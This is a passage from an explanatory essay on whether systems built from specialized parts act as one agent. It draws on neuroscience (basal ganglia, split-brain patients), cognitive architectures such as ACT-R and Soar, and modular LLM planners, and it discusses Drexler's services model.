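| Access | High, with gaps | Low for details of sight and touch | Medium: reports omit most of what staff know | Low: a service has only what its client sends |
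| Shared values | High, with conflicts such as hunger against a diet | Probably high | Medium: pay and targets align people who also have their own aims | Low: developers train each service for its own task |
| Persistence | High | High in daily life | High: a plan can outlast every employee | Low: the work ends with the task |

A system can be a fairly unified agent even if its parts are easy to remove. A company, for example, can sell its delivery trucks or hire outside accountants and still pursue the same plan.

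### Selecting one action

A hungry and thirsty animal can't walk to the berries and the stream at the same time. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) proposed that vertebrates solve this problem with a group of structures deep in the brain.

1. Separate systems for feeding, drinking, fleeing and so on each send the basal ganglia a signal, which is stronger the more urgent the action is.
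2. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which holds back the brain's movement centers.
3. The strongest signal silences the output cells for its own action and so releases that action.
4. The other actions stay blocked.

The competing systems could instead inhibit one another directly, but this would take far more wiring. If each of n systems inhibits all the others, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections. A central selector needs one connection from each system and one back, or 2n. For 20 systems, that is 380 connections compared with 40. Adding a 21st system would take 40 new connections with direct inhibition and 2 with a central selector.

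People with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, have trouble starting movements. In 2010 Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used light to activate cells in the basal ganglia of mice. Activating one set made the mice move more, and activating another made them freeze. But as David Marsden and José Obeso pointed out in 1994, surgeons can treat Parkinson's disease by destroying part of the basal ganglia's output, and the patients move better and can still choose what to do. The basal ganglia are therefore unlikely to be the brain's only selector.

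Choosing between berries and water also requires some way to compare them. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and worked out from the monkeys' choices how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other. Some neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, just above the eyes, tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, with activity in one patch of the lower frontal lobe rising with how much they would pay, whether for snacks, trinkets or gambles.

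Damage near this patch makes preferences less consistent. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2007 that patients with such damage were more likely than others to prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the evidence for value signals is weaker than it looks, because the brain could compare options directly without giving each a value. A unified agent could use either method, as long as the method settles conflicts between the parts in much the same way each time.

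### A decision recorded across the mouse brain

If one structure made all the choices, signs of a coming choice might appear mainly there. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, looked for these signs in almost every part of the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The probes recorded 621,733 units, some of them clusters of several neurons, in 279 brain areas.

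In each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the center. For long stretches of trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. The mice learned this and still earned a reward on 58.7 percent of trials when there was no pattern, so their choices drew on memory as well as sight.

A program then used activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved to predict which way a mouse would turn it. The predictions succeeded in many regions. The signals were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus, hypothalamus and cerebellum, but parts of the motor, touch and visual cortex also carried them. One of the strongest midbrain signals came from an output station of the basal ganglia, which fits the proposal by Redgrave and his colleagues.

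Information about the pattern itself was less widespread. It reached the visual part of the thalamus in about 34 milliseconds and the main visual area of the cortex in about 42. It reached some midbrain and hindbrain regions at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Activity in those regions built up gradually and also predicted the choice.

These results are evidence against a single place that holds all the information about a choice, but they don't rule out a single selector. By a tenth of a second before the movement, one structure may already have made the choice and sent the result everywhere else. The program also could not fully separate the choice from the side where the pattern appeared, because trained mice usually turned the wheel correctly. And a region with a choice signal may not be necessary for making the choice. Meshulam and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing regions that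 seemed to weigh evidence had little effect on behavior. But the selection condition requires only that the animal end up doing one thing, and many regions could decide that together.

### Making information available to all the parts

A selector also needs access to what the specialized parts have found. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind has a *global workspace*. Many specialized processes run at once outside awareness and compete to put information into the workspace. The winning information becomes available to all of them, which the theory identifies with becoming conscious. Once the smell of smoke is in the workspace, for example, a person can talk about it, remember where the exit is, and start walking. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later linked the workspace to long-distance connections in the brain, especially those of the *prefrontal cortex*, the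 front part of the frontal lobes.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) tested this theory against a rival, integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Supporters of integrated information theory expect to find that ability mainly toward the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected the data.

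The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The main analysis found this pair of bursts at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes. A program using prefrontal activity could distinguish faces from objects with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with over 95 percent using activity at the back of the brain. In the electrode recordings and brain scans, it could not identify which way a face was turned from prefrontal activity.

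The rival theory did no better overall. Activity at some electrodes at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, as the theory predicted, but the areas there did not stay synchronized. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers declined to pick a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

The missing prefrontal signals are a bigger problem for a theory of where conscious experience arises than for the idea that widely shared information helps unify an agent. Participants never had to use the direction of a face in the task, so the information may have been available for action without reaching the prefrontal cortex. One measure also showed a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and face and object areas at about the predicted time, but the measure chosen in advance did not.

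### Experiments on split brains

Cutting the corpus callosum greatly reduces communication between the two halves of the cortex but leaves each half largely intact. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the field of view and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used these facts to send information to one hemisphere at a time.

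*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives a typical example. A patient with closed eyes can name a comb held in the right hand but not one held in the left. When asked to use the object in the left hand, however, the patient combs their hair with it. The right hemisphere recognizes the comb, but the left hemisphere, which controls speech, does not.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on both sides of the dispute, describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could not explain why. In another experiment, Joe seemed to play a guessing game with himself. Researchers showed a digit to his right hemisphere, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. Two agents may have been communicating, or one agent may have known the digit and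 needed help to say it.

Outside the laboratory, the same patients behave normally in social situations and report feeling unchanged by the operation. Even in experiments, some information crosses between the hemispheres. Patients can judge whether two tilted lines, one on each side of the visual field, would meet if extended, although most can't judge whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

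In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues challenged the textbook account by testing two patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had completely cut. The patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides of their view, so their perception was divided. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and could report its location, orientation and identity far better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This held even when they were confident of their answers. The researchers concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues defended a similar view, that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

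In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offered three other explanations. Information about location may pass through connections below the cortex, which the surgeons did not cut. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the hand on its own side. And the hemispheres may use *cross-cueing*, in which one makes a tiny movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect.

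A patient called LB shows how cross-cueing might work. He could name digits from 2 to 9 shown only to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number stood out.

Another patient, JW, saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Both words influenced the drawing, but they didn't combine into one idea. In terms of the four conditions, the hemispheres shared control of an action without full access to each other.

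de Haan and colleagues agreed that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two. They suggested asking each hemisphere to make a free choice at the same time and using brain scans to read both answers. Two independent agents should often choose differently. They also took seriously the idea that the number might not be whole, or that two agents might share some experiences and decisions but not others.

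### A centimeter of fibers

The newest study, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), compares three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut (NR, TJ and LJ) with a fourth, BT, whose surgeon left about a centimeter at the back to avoid complications. That part normally carries visual information, so the researchers expected BT to compare things he saw but to fail at everything else.

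| Correct answers | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch located on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touch located on the matching spot of the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Object in the left hand named aloud | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, although that hand located touches on itself without error. When her right hand failed to copy patterns with colored blocks, she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built most of the patterns quickly.

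Many of the tests were very short. The researchers treated NR's 3 out of 5 for naming objects as chance and BT's 4 out of 5 as success, though the scores differ by only one object. NR also did the block test perfectly with both hands. TJ's results for touch are much stronger, because she had many trials and scored almost perfectly except when the information had to cross between hemispheres.

Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto's team had reported, and they see their results as support for the classic account. But their patients with complete cuts had undergone surgery only 6 to 34 months before the tests, while the patients in Pinto's 2017 study had lived with a split brain for many years. If people gradually learn to cross-cue, both sets of results could be accurate.

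Brain scans support the contrast between partial and complete cuts. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres stayed widely coordinated after partial cuts but not after complete ones. Fernandez reports that the researchers hypothesize BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibers during the six years after his operation. But coordinated activity doesn't prove that the hemispheres are communicating, since activity in two disconnected hemispheres could also rise and fall together if both receive the same input. A project in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's program examines this possibility by scanning eight patients while they watch a movie.

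### Minds without a single self

Some writers would say it is a mistake to look for what unifies a person. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of which is intelligent on its own. He called these processes "agents", though each is far simpler than a unified agent. In his example of a child playing with blocks, one process drives the child to build a tower and another to knock it down. If they stay deadlocked, the process in charge of playing loses influence, and a rival such as hunger takes over.

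Nothing in this picture corresponds to a self that weighs the options and decides. Minsky thought the idea of a self is useful anyway, partly because it keeps people from changing their minds too quickly. Nobody could finish a long project if each passing impulse could replace the goal. The idea of a self therefore helps a mind stick to its goals, whether or not any single part of it is the self.

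Robert Kurzban, who helped defend a broad definition of modules, argued in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010) that different modules can hold contradictory beliefs, so it may be pointless to ask which one the person "really" holds. He compared the part that talks to a press secretary rather than a president, because it explains decisions that other parts made and may not know the reasons for them. TJ's remark about her vision fits this description well, since her speaking hemisphere explained the trouble without access to its real cause.

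Both writers give good reasons to doubt that people know why they act, but neither shows that people fail to act as unified agents, since the same human being can be accurately described as many mechanisms and as one person. Kurzban's examples do lower the score for access, even in healthy people. For example, someone who condemns gossip and then gossips has failed to connect their judgment with their own behavior when it mattered.

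### Separate goals in one organism

Parts with different goals can even help the whole. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues simulated creatures that had to move around a grid to keep several bodily needs, such as food and water, in balance. One kind had a single learner, which received one overall reward for how well the creature met all its needs. The other had a separate learner for each need, rewarded only for that need.

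Each separate learner estimated how good each possible move would be for its own need. The creature added up the estimates for each move and made the move with the highest total. This can produce a compromise between needs.

| Move | Food learner | Water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| South | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The creature goes east, although neither learner ranks east first. Creatures with separate learners coped better than those with a single learner when the world changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored without instruction, because a learner whose need became urgent would pull the creature away from its usual places. A single learner tended to require random moves to discover as much.

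The result shows that a system can act as one organism even though no part of it has the goals of the whole. The creature's overall goal depends on the rule for adding up the estimates. If the designers counted the water learner's estimates twice, the same parts would make a creature with different priorities. These were simple creatures in a small world, so the result does not show that human motives work this way.

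Steve Byrnes thinks the parts of the brain get their shared values from one mostly hardwired part that steers the brain's learning. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says this part consists of evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that the rewards from these circuits lead, directly or indirectly, to all human desires, even those for compassion and justice. Without those rewards, the cortex could learn to predict the world, but the person would have no reason to prefer one future to another.

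Such circuits cannot contain ideas like "a scientist I admire", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of such a person. According to Asterisk, Byrnes suggests that other circuits connect learned ideas to innate responses by learning to predict how the innate system is about to react. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including one that estimates how rewarding a thought is overall.

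Some biological evidence fits this proposal. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the innate machinery. But the details remain largely untested, and evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker would reject the theory's claim that the cortex largely learns from scratch.

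If Byrnes is right, brain regions with very different specialties still share one set of rewards. This would also help explain why split-brain patients seem so ordinary. Surgeons cut connections between the two halves of the cortex, but both halves still belong to one body and depend on the same structures below the cortex.

### Rational parts without a common goal

A set of AI services need not have any counterpart to that reward system. In section 6 of his report, Drexler objected to the assumption that a system of highly intelligent agents would act as a single agent. In economics, a rational agent acts as if it maximizes a *utility function*, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Drexler argued that each service might fit this description while the whole system does not, because there is no standard way to combine many utility functions into one.

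A voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century illustrates this point. Suppose three services vote on whether a delivery should take route A, B or C.

| Service | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

Each service has a consistent ranking, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function fits these votes, because it would have to assign A a higher number than itself.

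The example shows that rational parts are not enough to make a rational whole. But a coordinator can give a collection of services one consistent ranking by adding up their numerical scores, as in Dulberg's simulation, instead of counting votes. Developers will often want such a coordinator, because a delivery system that keeps cycling between routes is useless. Still, ranking routes consistently is a narrow goal, and choosing them well does not require plans that extend beyond the delivery.

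### Specialization counts neither way

Comparing BT and TJ is almost a natural experiment on whether specialization matters. Both have left hemispheres that specialize in speech, and both had surgery that cut most or all of the corpus callosum. The most obvious difference between them is about a centimeter of fibers, yet BT combines information from both sides while TJ often cannot. Their medical histories also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the specialization of their hemispheres clearly does not explain why only BT can reliably combine the information.

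Dulberg's creatures with one learner and those with many differed greatly in how specialized their parts were, but both kinds acted as single organisms. Specialization by itself is therefore not evidence for or against unity. It can make unity harder to achieve, because parts that hold different information need to communicate more, but it does not determine whether they do.

A list of what each AI service specializes in is therefore little help in judging whether the whole set is an agent. Someone could connect the same services to a planner that reads all their outputs, scores them by one standard, and keeps its own goals from one task to the next. That would move the set most of the way toward the healthy person in the table without changing any single service. Ngo was worried about this kind of planner.

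## Modular architectures built to act as one agent

Engineers have been connecting specialized parts to a shared goal for decades. A *cognitive architecture* is a computer program with a fixed set of memories, processes and connections, meant to support any mental task. Many are also theories of the human mind. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, accepted that the mind has separate parts but insisted that "It is one mind that minds them all." Because designers chose the parts of these systems and the connections between them, it is much easier than in a brain to locate the goal and predict how changing a part would affect it.

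### Solving an equation in ACT-R

ACT-R is an architecture developed by the psychologist John Anderson (not Michael Anderson, who wrote about neural reuse) and his team. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes a 2004 version. Each module handles one kind of information, such as sights, hand movements or remembered facts. A module places its results in a *buffer*, a small store that holds one item at a time. The modules are largely encapsulated in Fodor's sense and communicate only through these buffers.

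A collection of if-then rules, called *productions*, connects the modules. About every 50 milliseconds, the program selects one rule whose conditions match the contents of the buffers. The rule then changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. *A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with the equation 7x + 3 = 38.

1. The visual module reads part of the equation, "+ 3", into its buffer.
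2. A rule fires and sets the goal for this step, which is to get rid of the + 3.
3. Another rule asks the memory module for the subtraction fact it needs.
4. The *imaginal module*, which holds the problem as worked out so far, changes the equation to 7x = 35.
5. The cycle repeats for the division, and the module for hand movements types 5.

The goal matters because the outside world rarely determines what to do. Someone who sees the numbers 64 and 36 could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone.

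The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) has a simpler program that shows how much a program depends on its goal buffer. Its memory contains the order of the numbers from 1 to 6, and its goal is to count from 2 to 4. It outputs 2 after 0.15 seconds and 3 after 0.25. At 0.30 seconds the memory module retrieves the fact that 5 comes after 4, but at the same moment a stopping rule fires, outputs 4 and empties the goal buffer. With no goal, the program halts, although its memory holds the facts needed to count to 6.

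When several rules match, ACT-R compares their utilities:

U = P × G − C

A rule's score is PG − C, where P is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. The program scores every rule this way, whichever modules the rule uses. Suppose a careful method has a P of 0.9 and a C of 6, while a guess has a P of 0.5 and a C of 1. If G is 10, the careful method scores 3 and the guess scores 4. If G is 20, the careful method scores 12 and the guess scores 9. Random noise sometimes leads the program to choose the lower-scoring rule, and the program updates P and C from experience.

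John Anderson's team also tested ACT-R against brain scans. Children aged 11 to 14 practiced solving equations over several days, and the researchers scanned them on the first and last days. The brain region matched to memory retrieval barely responded to equations such as 1x + 0 = 4, which require almost no arithmetic facts. The region matched to the goal module, the *anterior cingulate cortex*, responded more when an equation took more steps, but practice hardly changed its response. ACT-R predicted both results, since practice makes facts easier to retrieve but doesn't change the sequence of steps.

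The evidence that the brain has one region for the current goal is weaker. Anderson, Fincham and colleagues acknowledge that the cingulate often responds just like the other regions they studied. Four years earlier, the team had linked the goal buffer to a different part of the frontal lobe and reported that three separate regions responded to the number of subgoals people set in a planning puzzle. ACT-R's single goal buffer may be simpler than the way the brain handles goals. Its interfaces may also be too simple, because some brain regions seem to exchange information directly rather than through anything like ACT-R's central rules.

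These interfaces do make the program easy to extend. All its modules accept requests in the same format, according to *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R and its Translation* (2017), and programmers can add any module that communicates through buffers. But *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) notes that replacing a more fundamental part takes more than plugging in a module.

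### Soar and the Common Model

John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version of Soar, another long-lived architecture, in 1982. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that many rules in Soar work at once to propose and evaluate *operators*, which are actions such as going through a particular door. Soar then selects one.

If the rules cannot settle the choice, Soar reaches an *impasse* and automatically creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace for resolving it. For example, a delivery robot may have to choose between two corridors without knowing which is shorter. In the substate, it measures both on a map. The substate then disappears and the delivery continues. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, add that Soar turns the solution into a new rule, so the robot need not repeat the search. Soar can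 thus generate goals that its users never gave it, such as measuring the corridors, although each substate exists only to resolve an impasse in the task above it.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what ACT-R, Soar and similar systems have in common. Their *Common Model of Cognition* has five parts: perception, movement, a memory for facts, a memory for skills, and a working memory that holds the current goals and situation. The parts share information only through working memory, apart from a direct link between perception and movement.

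In the Common Model, planning consists of many short cycles, each of which selects one internal action and changes working memory. The model has no planning module that someone could remove to stop a system built on it from planning while keeping its other abilities.

Andrea Stocco and his colleagues tested the Common Model in 2021 with brain scans of 200 people who had done seven kinds of task. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and compared diagrams of how those regions influence one another. The Common Model fit the scans better than six rivals, three hierarchical and three built around a central hub. This result supports the model's connections more than its list of parts, because the researchers chose the regions before comparing the diagrams.

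### A separate module for the goal

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an architecture with a separate module for the goal. This *cost module* gives each situation a number that is higher for worse situations.

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions, a₁ to aₙ.
3. The *world model* predicts the state that would follow each action, s₁ to sₙ.
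4. The cost module scores the predicted states.
5. The actor changes the proposed actions to make the total cost, C(s₁) + … + C(sₙ), as low as it can.
6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again.

Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts the others for the current task. Part of the cost is fixed, like pain or hunger, and the rest comes from a learned component that predicts future costs. The fixed part has much the same role as the hardwired circuits in Byrnes's account of the brain.

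Researchers have since built some of this design. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and others at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene in an abstract form that leaves out much of the visual detail. After further training on about 62 hours of robot video, a version of it could plan movements for robot arms in new laboratories. The user supplied a picture of the desired result, and the system searched for actions whose predicted outcome best matched it. A different picture would give the same network a different goal. The system had no configurator and nothing like pain or hunger, so it did not test the most agent-like parts of LeCun's proposal.

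It is unclear how easily the modules in LeCun's architecture could be swapped. He wanted error signals to pass between modules so that training could adjust them to work together. A cost module trained on one world model's internal representations might not work with another's. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, place LeCun's approach among those that rely on uniform architectures and offer limited support for recombining modules. They prefer modules that developers can retrain or upgrade one at a time, but acknowledge that these are harder to coordinate and can pass errors to one another.

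### A planner made from copies of one model

A *large language model* is a network trained to generate text. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built a planner from six modules, each a separate copy of the large language model GPT-4 with its own instructions. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

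The idea came from the observation that such models had the abilities a task required but failed to use them together. When a model had to find a route through a building, it often moved between rooms with no connecting door, yet it could identify the same move as impossible when asked about it separately.

| Module | Job | Brain region the researchers compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
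| Actor | Proposes moves | None |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out what a move would lead to | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

The comparisons with the brain are loose. The monitor here is matched to the anterior cingulate cortex, but John Anderson's team matched that same region to ACT-R's goal module. Setting a goal and catching an illegal move are different jobs, so at least one of these matches is incomplete.

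The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers replaced the disks with numbers in lists so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the puzzle it had seen in training. The planner used *tree search*, considering two moves at each step and looking two steps ahead.

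| System | Three-disk puzzles solved | Moves that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Full planner | 74% | 0% |
| Planner without the task decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Planner without tree search | 32% | 0% |
| Planner without the monitor | 27% | 31% |
| Full planner using Llama3-70B, a smaller model | 50% | 2% |

On four-disk puzzles, which were harder than any of the examples, the planner solved 24 percent and GPT-4 alone solved at most 5 percent. The planner also solved 95 percent of four-step route-finding problems, compared with at most 47 percent for GPT-4 alone. Its advantage was smaller on 100 multi-step reasoning questions, where it scored 87.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 84.7 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. The planner did worse on a route-finding task in which the rewards changed value partway through,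 averaging 48 percent compared with 54 percent for the best version of GPT-4 alone. It also needed about 43 calls to the model for each three-disk puzzle. All these tests used language models from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about whether newer models benefit from the same structure.

The planner had the same goal, a particular arrangement of disks, in every experiment that removed or replaced one of its parts. Replacing GPT-4 with a smaller model made the planner less successful, and removing the monitor caused it to break the rules in nearly a third of its moves. Following the rules depended on the monitor alone, whereas the program supplied the goal or a subgoal to several modules.

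Drexler's safeguard of withholding information would do little here. The researchers can leave a fact out of a module's instructions, but each module still contains everything GPT-4 learned in training. The actor could probably do much of the monitor's job if someone changed the actor's instructions.

### Agents with many parts

In *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024) take the comparison with the brain further by proposing an agent with ten modules, including perception, memory, emotion and language, each matched to one or more brain areas. Developers would fill each module with whatever tool suits it, such as an image-recognition network for early vision or a language model for the front of the brain. Decision-making, reasoning and optimization all share one area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. None of the modules is for goals or motives, and instructions from outside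 determine which modules become active.

Other designs are less systematic. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), an extract from a long survey of the field, criticizes many agents for combining perception, memory and planning modules in a piecemeal way. Fan and Lan reached a similar view by comparing ten older architectures with dozens of recent systems. They warn that a shared label can hide large differences. For example, a "planner" only writes text in one system but keeps another committed to a course of action.

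Some older architectures keep an intention until a specified condition triggers reconsideration, which prevents both drifting from the goal and endless replanning. Fan and Lan found parts of this mechanism in recent agents, but no system in their sample combined persistent intentions, reconsideration and the ability to change methods during a task. They covered a limited set of systems, and nobody had independently repeated their classification. If they are right, many current agents are weakest at persistence, one of the four conditions for unity.

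Mixture-of-experts models also work as agents, although nobody assigns their experts particular jobs. The Chinese company Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K2, with downloadable weights in 2025. According to its technical report, each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 experts. The router picks eight of them for each piece of text, and one further expert processes every piece, so the model uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time. When it could run commands and edit files, Kimi K2 solved 65.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults.

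Kimi K2's router may choose different experts from one word to the next, but the model can still work on one fault through many steps because its instructions and the record of its work remain available whichever experts are active. Moonshot trained the experts and the router together, so an expert from another model would not work in Kimi K2. Engineers can rely instead on the interface of the whole model, which receives text and returns text or commands. A company can replace Kimi K2 with another model and keep the same instructions.

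### Replacing a part and keeping the goal

| System | Where the goal is | A part someone could replace | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | The goal buffer | The visual module, with one for hearing | None |
| Soar | Working memory | The module that controls movement | The main goal stays, but new impasses may create different subgoals |
| LeCun's design | The cost module, as the configurator sets it | The world model | None, if the cost module can interpret the new predictions |
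| The six-module planner | Text that the program gives to several modules | The language model inside them | None, though success may fall |
| The ten-module agent | Instructions from outside | The image-recognition network | None |
| An agent running on Kimi K2 | Its instructions, along with tendencies from training | The whole model | The instructions stay, but the tendencies change |

Drexler associated modularity with composing parts whose functions people already know. ACT-R and the six-module planner are built from such parts, yet each selects its actions to pursue one goal. Well-defined interfaces let people replace the parts, but the whole system can still be an agent.

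How much a modular system acts like an agent depends largely on how long its goal lasts. The six-module planner returns a list of moves and stops, much like Drexler's translation service. The counting program halts when its goal buffer is empty, but a programmer could keep it working toward a long-term aim by adding one rule that refills the buffer from memory after every task.

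## Specialization that appears in language models without being designed

The designers of ACT-R and the six-module planner decided what each part would do. A language model usually has no such plan, because training adjusts all its weights together until it predicts text well. Its neurons may still specialize, as neurons in other networks have. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) mention two earlier examples in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained simple *recurrent networks*, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on several tasks and found groups of neurons that each worked on only one task. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognize both faces and objects in images, and the networks developed separate pathways for each.

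Language models are a harder case because one model handles grammar, arithmetic and casual conversation, all as text. Most are *transformers*, which have dozens of layers, each with two main parts. The *attention* part brings in information from earlier words, and the *feed-forward* part then processes each word separately.

### Borrowing a localizer from neuroscience

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) searched 18 language models with the kind of functional localizer used to find the language network in a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. These units were the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

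In ten of the models, the researchers then ablated the 1 percent of units most selective for language. After losing a random 1 percent of its units instead, a model could usually still finish "The quick brown fox" in the normal way. With its language units ablated, one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating only 0.125 percent of units, about 164 in a model with 131,072, substantially lowered scores on three language tests.

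Localizers for two other brain networks worked less well. The researchers looked for a counterpart to the multiple-demand network by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems, and for theory of mind by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind. The models had at most 13 billion weights, and the team used a single test for each ability, so larger models or broader tests might have given clearer results.

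A model without its language units also could not interpret questions, so it failed every task. By contrast, S.A. and P.R., the two people with severe aphasia, could still understand pictured events. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that these models take only text as input, which makes it hard to test whether their other abilities remain after a loss of language.

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared the circuits for grammar and word meaning with those for reasoning and recalling facts. They found some separation between the two groups, but the grammatical tasks shared little circuitry with one another, so they found no clear counterpart to a single language network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more sharing within one part of grammar.

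### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues, including Evelina Fedorenko, objected that "reasoning" covers kinds of thinking that the human brain handles in separate networks. They chose 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a brain network. The language tasks covered grammar and word meaning, and the formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. A typical physical task asked whether a rubber duck floats, and a typical social task asked how someone feels after losing a competition. They studied six models from four model families, with 24 to 123 billion weights each.

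Each test item was a pair of nearly identical prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To find out what one neuron contributes, researchers can run the model on the first prompt, give that neuron the activity it has on the second, and see how the answer changes. But these models have 1.3 to 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so this would take millions of runs for every pair. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

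attribution of neuron i = (zᵢ on the original prompt − zᵢ on the alternative prompt) × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity, and the gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer would change if that activity increased slightly. An example with three invented neurons shows why the formula needs both factors.

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
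|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Neuron A gets the highest score because it is the only one that both distinguishes singular from plural nouns and affects the choice of verb. Neuron B distinguishes the nouns best but hardly affects the verb, while neuron C affects the verb but barely distinguishes the nouns. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in a neuron's activity, which is only approximately true.

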